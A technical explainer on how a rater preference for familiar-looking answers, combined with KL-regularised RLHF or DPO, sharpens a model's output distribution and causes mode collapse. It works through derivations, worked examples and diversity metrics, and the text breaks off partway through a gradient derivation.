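# Reward functions that mix usefulness with a preference for typical outputs, and whether they cause mode collapse

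## What are a typicality preference and mode collapse?

A language model shows mode collapse when its outputs concentrate on a few answers although many others are as good. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five requests for a joke about coffee. All five replies are the same pun, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Asking instead for five jokes with their probabilities produces different jokes, including serviceable ones about a latte that goes to therapy and a cold brew on a gap year.

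A typicality preference is one proposed cause of mode collapse. A rater or reward function has this preference if it scores the more familiar-looking of two answers higher when both do the task equally well. An answer's true utility is how well it does the task, regardless of how familiar it looks, and answers with equal true utility form a tie. For example, there are many ties among jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues argue that the data developers use to train chat models contains a typicality preference, and that the preference could cause mode collapse even if every later step of training worked perfectly.

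### From probabilities to rewards

For a prompt x, a language model assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y | x). When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%.

Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of many numbers below one and is usually tiny. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm. In natural logarithms, an answer with a probability of one in a hundred has a log-probability of −4.6, and one with a probability of one in a million has −13.8. Long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones because they contain more tokens, so comparisons often use the average log-probability per token.

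The reference model, π_ref, is the model that training starts from or stays close to. It is usually the pretrained base model, which has learned only to predict text from very large collections of writing. Its log-probability for an answer, log π_ref(y | x), serves as the measure of typicality because such a model gives high probability to the sort of thing people often write. For example, it gives "once upon a time" a much higher probability than "once upon a Tuesday". The measure is still a proxy, since a phrase can be common on the web and look odd to a particular rater.

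Preference data are records of which of two answers a rater preferred. One record might hold the mugging joke, the latte joke and a note that the rater picked the first. To turn such choices into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r, and the chance that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

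The probability that raters choose one output over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, raters choose each output half the time. They choose an output 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. The same formula gives the reward difference from how often raters choose each output. If they pick the more familiar of two equally useful jokes 60% of the time, the familiar joke's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. True utility can't explain this difference, because the jokes are equally useful.

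A reward model learns from preference data to score answers, including answers no rater has seen. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes in three steps. People evaluate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their evaluations, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores. Anything that raters consistently favour can become part of the score, whether or not the developer wanted it. Zhang and colleagues write such a score as true utility plus α times typicality, where a positive α represents a preference for typical answers.

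The reinforcement-learning step often carries a KL penalty, a charge for moving the trained model's output distribution away from the reference model's. Training then maximises the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β sets the strength of the charge and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all answers y.

Suppose the reference model tells four jokes, each with probability 1/4. A trained model that keeps this distribution has no penalty. A trained model that tells only the mugging joke has a divergence of log 4, about 1.39, so its penalty is 1.39β. It scores higher than the unchanged model only if the mugging joke's reward exceeds the average reward of the four jokes by more than 1.39β.

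Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability over answers. A model that tells four jokes equally often has an entropy of 1.39, and one that always tells the same joke has an entropy of zero. The model that nearly always named California has an entropy of about 0.2, compared with 3.9 if it had named all fifty states equally often.

Post-training turns a base model into a usable assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, using preference data either to train a reward model, as in RLHF, or to adjust the language model directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct.

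The open model family Olmo 3 follows this sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), reports that the "Think" version went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. Raters' preference for familiar text directly affects only the DPO stage, so the stage at which a model loses variety is a clue to the cause.

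### What counts as collapse

The mode of a distribution is its most probable value. The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator is trained to fool a second network. A generator meant to draw all ten digits might draw only three or four. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) did much to popularize the term for chat models. The post describes one of the best-known early examples, in which OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time to odd questions such as whether bugs are real. The post at first attributed this to RLHF, but its author later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, the model had been trained by a different method.

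A model can lose variety without collapsing. For example, its answers to arithmetic problems become less varied when it stops making mistakes, which is an improvement. Casper and colleagues give a subtler case. If an assistant is 90% sure that the answer to a question is "yes", it does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. In other cases people want the variety itself, such as a balance of men and women across many generated characters.

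When a computer can check answers, researchers can separate the loss of varied correct answers from the loss of varied mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity across all of a model's outputs and then among the correct ones only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was still missing among correct answers, so most of the loss was real narrowing. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was under 10%, and the model had mostly stopped making varied mistakes. This split depends on how diversity is measured, however, because the trained model's correct HumanEval programs were rather alike in structure. Jokes and stories can't be checked for correctness in this way, so someone has to judge whether the neglected answers were as good, and arguments about mode collapse in creative writing often depend on that judgement.

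### Two senses of "typical"

If typicality means log-probability, the most typical answer is the mode, the single most probable one. In information theory, the typical set instead contains the outcomes whose log-probability is close to average, meaning all x for which |−log P(x) − H| < ε, where H is the entropy of the distribution and ε is a small margin.

A biased coin shows how much the two senses can differ. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, considers 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The average log-probability of a sequence is −67.3.

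| Number of heads | Log-probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Chance of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −51.1 | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 80 | −59.2 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.00001 |
| 60 | −67.3 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.08 |

All heads is the most probable sequence, about eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but it is only one sequence. The chance of seeing between 50 and 70 heads is about 97%, and every sequence in that range has a log-probability within about 4 of the average. The log-probability of all heads is 16 above the average, far outside the typical set. The effect grows with length. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) states the general result that, when the margin is measured per toss, the typical set contains nearly all of the probability once the sequence is long enough.

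Text behaves similarly. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains that ordinary sampling from a language model almost always yields members of the typical set, and hardly ever the single most likely sequence. People seem to write like this too. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) proposes that each word in natural writing carries about as much information as expected from its context, and its measurements of human text fit the proposal.

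Yoshida illustrates what this means for style with a four-word sentence in which every slot has one common word with a probability of 10% and ninety rare words with 1% each. About two thirds of the sentences drawn from this distribution contain no common word. The most probable sentence, made of the four common words, appears about once in ten thousand draws.

A reward that rises with log-probability favours that bland sentence. A reward for resembling ordinary human writing would instead be highest for log-probabilities near the average, and lower for both the bland sentence and word salad. A model can therefore become more "typical", in the sense of producing more probable text, while its outputs look less and less like a sample of what people write.

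### How researchers measure diversity

Detecting mode collapse requires measuring diversity across many answers, usually several to the same prompt, because reading one output at a time will not reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that collapsed outputs still score well individually on the measures in use, even as the distribution narrows.

The simplest common measure is embedding distance. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher then averages the distance over all pairs of answers. An average of zero means the network detects no difference in meaning between the answers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that such averages become less sensitive as diversity rises. With two equally common and wholly different kinds of answer, the average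 distance is 0.5, with four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875, so each doubling of the number of kinds adds less to the average.

The Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct answers in a set. For n answers, it is exp(−Σ λ log λ), the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues λ of K/n, where K is the table of similarities between all the answers. Five identical jokes score 1, five wholly different jokes score 5, and four copies of one joke plus one different joke score about 1.65. In the Olmo 3 study, sixteen stories by the base model scored 6.9 on average, and sixteen stories by the fully trained models scored about 2.6.

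Both measures depend on what counts as similar, and that choice can reverse a result. On those same story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of word sequences in the Think model's output rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling more similar stories in more varied words. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measure variety without comparing wording. A language model labels each story by eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name, and the score is the average entropy of the labels. This method also shows which attribute became less varied.

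For tasks with checkable answers the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over problems.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Their code-writing model Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. Variety helps when there are many attempts. Raising the sampling temperature spreads out a model's choices, and the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

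Two hypothetical models show how pass@k relates to collapse. One always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with five attempts the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 97%. Olmo 3 showed a similar but smaller effect on HumanEval, where the Instruct version trailed the Think version on single attempts (81.2% against 87.7%) but overtook it at sixteen (98.2% against 95.7%). However, pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, since sixteen copies of one correct program score the same as sixteen different ones. A model can therefore collapse completely onto one of several equally correct programs and keep a perfect score.

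## What does an optimiser do with a reward that mixes usefulness and typicality?

When raters slightly prefer familiar text, the reward that developers learn from their choices mixes true utility with typicality. In a shortened form of the notation that Zhang and colleagues use, it is

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε,

where ε is noise. If α is 0.1, a joke that the reference model tells ten times as often as another gains 0.23 in reward for that reason alone. The noise depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it raises or lowers all answers to a prompt together. That is a convenient simplification, since real reward models also make errors that differ from one answer to the next.

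### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, which the notation can then leave out, training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)].

Consider the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives r(y) + β log π_ref(y) = β log π*(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into J leaves

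J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same proof to treat reinforcement learning as movement towards a fixed target. The reward, the reference model and β determine that target before training starts.

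The last step is to insert the mixed reward. Since exp(α log π_ref / β) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The noise multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, exp(ε/β), so dividing by Z removes it. Among answers with equal true utility, probability is then proportional to π_ref^γ. The sharpening exponent γ is 1 if raters have no typicality preference and above 1 if they have one.

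Because γ contains α divided by β, a weak preference for typical outputs can have a large effect when β is small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. In the earlier example of two equally useful jokes, raters pick the more familiar one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. If the reference model tells the familiar joke four times as often as the other, α is about 0.29. With β at 0.1, γ is 3.9, and the optimal model tells the familiar joke about 230 times as often as the other. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the result doesn't depend on training a separate reward model.

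The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) state both assumptions as working hypotheses in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Real training stops early and often has no explicit KL penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, still consider the formula a reasonable approximation, because the model usually remains close to where it started when training stops early. The path that training takes to the optimum can also break ties between answers, since *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward itself.

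### The KL penalty already contains a typicality reward

The 1 in γ = 1 + α/β comes from the KL penalty. Writing out the logarithm of the ratio splits the penalty in two, an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The first part of the KL penalty is an entropy bonus, and the second is average typicality, which has the same form as the raters' preference for typical outputs. Adding an ordinary KL penalty therefore rewards typicality with weight β, even if no rater prefers typical outputs.

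Collecting the two typicality terms gives a simpler objective with a total typicality weight a and an entropy weight b:

J(π) = average r_true + a · average log π_ref + b · H(π), where a = α + β and b = β.

When an optimiser maximises expected usefulness r_true, plus a times the expected log-probability of its outputs under the reference model π_ref, plus b times the entropy of its own policy, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(a/b) · exp(r_true/b). The exponent on the reference model is therefore γ = a/b. An ordinary KL penalty sets a equal to b, so γ = 1. Adding a preference for typical outputs raises a but not b, which pushes γ above 1.

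The mathematics doesn't require that link. Slocum and colleagues let the developer choose the entropy weight (their α) and the typicality weight (their β) separately. *FERPO* (2026) adds an entropy term of weight τ to a KL penalty of weight λ, which makes a = λ and b = τ + λ. Its γ is therefore below 1 whenever τ is positive, and is one half when τ = λ. The reference in *FERPO* is the policy that generated the latest training samples, so repeated updates flatten the distribution relative to a changing model rather than a fixed base model.

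| Objective | Typicality weight a | Entropy weight b | γ | Effect on equally useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, no typicality preference | β | β | 1 | They keep the reference model's proportions |
| KL penalty with a typicality preference | α + β | β | 1 + α/β | Common answers gain on rare ones |
| Entropy bonus only, no typicality preference | 0 | b | 0 | They become equally likely |
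| Entropy bonus only, with a typicality preference | α | b | α/b | Common answers stay ahead |
| Separately chosen weights | a | b | a/b | Proportions sharpen if a > b and flatten if a < b |

The fourth row shows that a developer can't remove a typicality preference by dropping the reference model from the penalty, because the preference is also in the reward.

### Four equally useful jokes

Suppose the reference model produces four equally useful jokes about coffee, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At the optimum, each joke's probability is its original probability raised to the power γ, divided by the sum of these powers. At γ = 2 the powers are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the most common joke gets 0.16/0.30, or 0.53. The last column of the table is the exponential of the entropy, which gives the effective number of jokes.

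| γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1.2 |

The rarest joke disappears first. Joke B keeps its share at γ = 2 because its gains from C and D offset its loss to A, but by γ = 5 joke A is four times as common as B, although the reference model produces them almost equally often. The chance that five separate requests all produce the same joke rises from 1.3% at γ = 1 to 5% at γ = 2, 30% at γ = 5 and 76% at γ = 10.

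*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same optimum that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. Joke D does keep a probability above zero in every row, but this is a very weak guarantee of variety. At γ = 5, a user would have to ask about 1,300 times to hear the joke once.

### How much better must a rare joke be?

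Now suppose joke D is funnier than the rest. Dividing the optimal probabilities of two answers makes Z cancel, a step that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use throughout their analysis of the ordinary KL penalty. With the two weights, the result is

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = (a/b) · log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r_true(y₁) − r_true(y₂)]/b.

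The two answers are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero. A rare answer therefore draws level with a common one when its extra true utility equals

a · log [π_ref(common)/π_ref(rare)].

The entropy weight cancels out, so the usefulness advantage that a less typical joke needs depends only on a. Joke D is a quarter as likely as joke A under the reference model, so it needs an advantage of a · log 4, or about 1.39a, to match joke A. The following figures assume β = 0.1 and three equally useful rivals.

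| α | γ | Extra utility for D to match A | Extra utility for D to be told half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters without a typicality preference would pick a joke with an advantage of 0.14 about 53% of the time, and one with an advantage of 0.69 about 67% of the time. So in the last row, about two thirds of unbiased raters would have to prefer joke D for it to become as common as joke A. The actual raters in that row would choose D only 53% of the time, because their preference for familiar text reduces its advantage by 0.55, to 0.14.

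Under this reward, lowering β makes it easier for a clearly better rare joke to win, but it reduces variety among equally useful jokes. With α held at 0.1, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the handicap from 0.28 to 0.15, because a is smaller. It also raises γ from 2 to 11, so equally useful jokes collapse onto the most common one. A developer who checks only whether the best answers win could see an improvement and miss this loss of variety. Without a typicality preference, γ stays at 1 however small β becomes, so weakening the KL penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally useful jokes.

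Exact ties may be uncommon, however, and a small b magnifies any other difference. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Slocum and colleagues consider raters who split 80 to 20 between two answers. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises that 4:1 ratio to the tenth power, so the majority's choice gets 99.9999% of the probability if both answers were equally likely under the reference model.

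They extend the argument to raters who barely care which of two synonyms a writer uses, and predict that the optimal model will nearly always choose the same one. Whether it does depends on β. If raters split 51 to 49, the optimal model splits only about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, but 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which would explain mode collapse without a typicality preference. The two-weight form is more specific, because one of the penalty's two terms is an entropy bonus that protects variety, but this bonus is small compared with differences in reward. When b = 1, the optimum gives each answer a probability equal to the share of raters who favour it, adjusted for the reference model.

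The two explanations differ in which answers a model should keep giving after training. A small entropy weight magnifies any slight preference among raters, which could be for an unusual answer, whereas a typicality preference consistently favours answers that were already common in the base model. Counting a trained model's distinct answers therefore can't tell the two apart. A researcher also needs the base model's probabilities for the answers that the trained model kept and for equally good ones that it lost.

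### The reference model's own bias

Xiao and colleagues make a different objection to the KL penalty. They assume a perfect reward model, in the sense that it represents raters' preferences exactly, and ask whether the trained model's answers match those preferences. For two answers the optimum gives

p(y₁) = p_ref(y₁) p_reward(y₁) / [p_ref(y₁) p_reward(y₁) + p_ref(y₂) p_reward(y₂)].

Here p_ref gives the reference model's probabilities for the two answers, and p_reward gives probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). The result is proportional to the product of the two, so it matches the raters' split only if β = 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

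For example, suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, 60% of raters prefer tea, and the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea. With β = 1, the trained model suggests coffee 86% of the time, despite the majority's preference. If the reference model's split is 99 to 1, coffee gets 98.5%. As the split approaches 100 to 0, tea vanishes from the trained model's suggestions, whatever raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse", and they show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the broad family of f-divergences doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

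The algebra is correct, but how much of mode collapse it explains depends on β. At β = 0.1, the same raters' 60 to 40 split becomes odds of 58 to 1 in favour of tea. This outweighs the reference model's odds of 9 to 1 against it, so the model suggests tea 87% of the time. At typical settings, exaggerating the raters' majority preference can therefore be a bigger problem than inheriting the reference model's bias.

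Xiao and colleagues also looked for such lopsided splits in practice. They generated two answers to each prompt, using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the reference model's probabilities for the pair. One answer very often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect differences in answer length are responsible.

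A large difference in probability between two whole texts is weak evidence of lost variety, though. In 100 tosses of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, two random sequences can easily differ by seven heads, which makes one 17 times as probable as the other. Yet the coin almost never repeats a sequence. A language model can likewise give two stories very unequal probabilities while writing a different story every time.

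With γ = 1, the reference term preserves the base model's proportions among equally useful answers. It can explain why a trained model fails to match its raters, but not why the model becomes narrower than the base model when answers tie exactly. That narrowing requires γ above 1, unequal rewards, or something in the training process.

Removing the reference term also has a drawback. Xiao and colleagues prove that the optimum reproduces raters' shares only if the regulariser is an entropy bonus of weight one, plus any terms that don't affect the result. In the two-weight form, this means a = 0 and b = 1 for a reward without a typicality preference. When they trained OPT-1.3B this way, it stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. The difference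 was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15 with the entropy bonus and 5.48 with the KL penalty.

The likely reason is that nonsensical strings far outnumber sensible ones. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. If one in 10⁴⁰ makes sense and the entropy weight is one, each sensible string needs a reward about 92 higher than the nonsense for the sensible strings together to get half of the probability. A reward model trained on comparisons between readable answers has no examples from which to learn such a gap. The KL penalty's typicality term normally excludes nonsense, so some reward for typicality is necessary unless something else excludes it. Xiao and colleagues solve this by applying the pure entropy term only to answers that have a high enough probability under the reference model.

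Even a perfect version of the method would keep a typicality preference that raters actually have. The method is judged by how well it agrees with raters, so a reward containing α log π_ref counts as correct. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref^α · exp(r_true), so for any positive α, a typical answer remains more probable than an equally useful but less typical one.

### Where extreme sharpening leads

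As γ grows, all the probability among tied answers moves to the one that is most likely under the reference model, which is joke A in the coffee example. For longer texts, the most likely string overall may not be an answer at all.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences, according to a standard neural model. Checking every possible translation is impossible, but adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string, and for sentences longer than 40 tokens it nearly always was. Ordinary approximate search produced good translations only because it failed to find the most probable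 ones. Requiring a minimum length didn't fix the problem, since many of the most probable translations that met it were still far too short.

Larger language models behave similarly. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find each model's most probable replies to 1,000 instructions. For the base model LLaMA-7B, 70.7% of these replies were empty, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned on complete replies. When LLaMA's most probable reply wasn't empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

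Their explanation applies even to a perfectly trained model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as a blank. Each good abstract has a minute probability because there are so many of them, so a bad output becomes the most probable string once the fraction of bad examples exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. A perfectly trained model would reproduce these probabilities, and a person sampling from it would practically never see the bad output. For a short sentence with only twenty good translations, the bad examples would have to make up a third of the data.

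This account also predicts that tasks with few good answers should not produce degenerate modes. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of single words and found that, as predicted, the empty string was almost never the most probable output. Degenerate modes are therefore mainly a problem for open-ended writing, which is also where ties are most common.

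A blank reply has lower true utility than a good joke, but the formula can still favour it. Suppose a reference model gives a blank reply a log-probability of −12, so it leaves the reply blank about once in 160,000 requests. Otherwise it tells one of an enormous number of jokes, each with a log-probability of −40. With β = 0.1 and γ = 2, the jokes need a utility advantage of 1.6 over the blank to make up half of the replies. Unbiased raters would then prefer a joke to a blank 83% of the time, which is an easy condition to meet. At γ = 5 the jokes need an advantage of 10, or odds of 22,000 to 1. Ordinary preference data would hardly contain enough comparisons to establish a gap that large.

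Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their claim only to a set S of answers with equal true utility. They suggest including only meaningful responses in S, reasoning that a well-trained model is unlikely to produce nonsense. Within S, an answer's probability is exactly proportional to π_ref^γ, whatever happens outside S. Without the restriction to S, the most typical response might not be an answer at all. Because of the restriction, the formula describes how the model divides its probability among good answers, but not how often it gives one.

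There is some evidence that the most probable meaningful answer is a sensible one. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, they found mostly fluent and relevant text when the length allowed a complete sentence. They could search only outputs of up to twelve tokens, from a translation model and a small story-writing model. Strong sharpening within S should therefore lead to a stock answer, like the mugging joke.

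Zhang and colleagues also consider answers in S that are only approximately tied. If their utilities differ by at most δ, the ratio of any two answers' probabilities is within a factor of exp(δ/β) of what the tie formula gives. A difference of 0.05 changes the ratio by a factor of at most 1.65 when β is 0.1, but by up to 148 when β is 0.01. With a weak KL penalty (small β), answers must be very nearly equal in utility for typicality to determine which is more likely.

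Moderate sharpening of long texts has a different effect from the collapse onto one joke. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, raising the probability of every sequence of 100 tosses to the power γ and renormalising is equivalent to using a more biased coin. At γ = 2 the coin lands heads 69% of the time, and its output is still spread over roughly 10²⁷ sequences. At γ = 5 it lands heads 88% of the time. The all-heads sequence becomes common only around γ = 10, where it has an 18% chance. Words in a story depend on one another, unlike coin tosses, but the comparison suggests that raising γ could make long texts blander well before it makes them repeat.

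How large γ is for a long text also depends on what raters respond to. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α, at around 0.6, from the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to that average, the typicality term for an answer of L tokens is α log π_ref / L, and for answers of equal length the exponent is

γ = 1 + α/(βL).

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, inserting the estimate into the original formula gives γ = 7. The corrected exponent is 1.3 for a joke of twenty tokens and 1.01 for a story of five hundred. The preference still favours the story with more predictable wording. If one story's average log-probability per token is 0.3 higher than another's, its odds rise by a factor of about 6, whereas under the original formula they would rise by a factor of e⁹⁰⁰ over five hundred tokens.

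## How are ties among equally useful answers broken?

When two answers are equally useful, something other than usefulness determines how a trained model splits probability between them. It can be the reference model, small errors in the reward, the path that training takes, or chance in sampling.

### Exact ties at the optimum

Verifiable rewards usually give 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, so all correct answers tie. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, weakening the KL penalty then doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. If the base model writes one correct proof fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal model at any penalty strength β.

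The reference model's probabilities also break ties when the penalty is the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This penalty has a reputation for protecting variety because it penalises a model for neglecting answers that the reference model gives. Its optimum is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model.

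A typicality preference raises the ratio of two tied answers' probabilities under the reference model to the power γ. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes this as a change of temperature, because adding the reference model's log-likelihood to the reward has the same effect as sharpening the reference model, here to a temperature of 1/γ. If the reference model gives two tied answers in the ratio 5:3, the more common one gets 50% of their combined probability under an entropy bonus alone, 62.5% under an ordinary KL penalty and 74% at γ = 2.

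However, an entropy bonus equalises probability across equally good strings of text, and one idea can be worded in many ways. If one pun has 35 wordings and another has seven, all equally good, the first pun gets five sixths of the total probability.

### Near-ties

When a reward model scores the answers, most ties are only approximate. A reward gap of Δ multiplies the optimal odds between two answers by exp(Δ/β), so with β at 0.01, a gap of 0.023 multiplies them by ten. That gap corresponds to raters splitting 50.6 to 49.4, and they would have to compare the same pair about 7,500 times before the sampling error was as small as the difference. In practice, errors in the reward model will often decide these near-ties.

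*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) reproduces a pair of this kind from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset. A user wants help with a running routine, and both replies ask what sort of running or programme they want. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two replies an average reward difference of 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so which reply is favoured depends on which of the ten models the developer uses. If the reference model gave the replies equal probability, a reward model one standard deviation from that average would make one reply about nine times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and billions of times as likely at β = 0.01.

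Some training procedures periodically replace the reference model with the current model, which makes near-ties even more fragile. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of replacement have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 treat near-ties as one round at β = 0.01 would. If the reward also contains a typicality preference measured against the original base model, the sharpening exponent becomes 1 + kα/β. The equivalence is only approximate in practice. In the experiments, it held for the reward model's scores, but resetting the reference achieved a higher true reward than lowering β did.

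When the rarer answer is slightly better, β can also determine which answer is more likely. In an example by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer is 6.7 times as likely as another under the reference model but earns a reward of 0.75, while the rarer answer earns 1. The rarer answer gets 20% of their combined probability at β = 0.5, 44% at 0.15, 65% at 0.1 and 96% at 0.05. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that crossing the threshold where the more likely answer changes can look like a sudden change in behaviour, although the formula is smooth.

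### Why the route matters

These results describe the optimum of training, but an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training often doesn't reach it. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. At the optimum, the model would output the two numbers in the same proportions as the base model. Yet across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

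A theorem by Sinha, Elango and Liu in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes, and they leave out the KL penalty. Each outcome i has an adjustable score z_i, called a logit, and its probability p_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all outcomes. Training raises the expected reward by moving each logit in proportion to its effect on that reward, which is

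dz_i/dt = p_i a_i.

Here a_i is the outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. The factor p_i appears because the model can learn from an outcome only when it samples it, and it samples common outcomes more often. The log-ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

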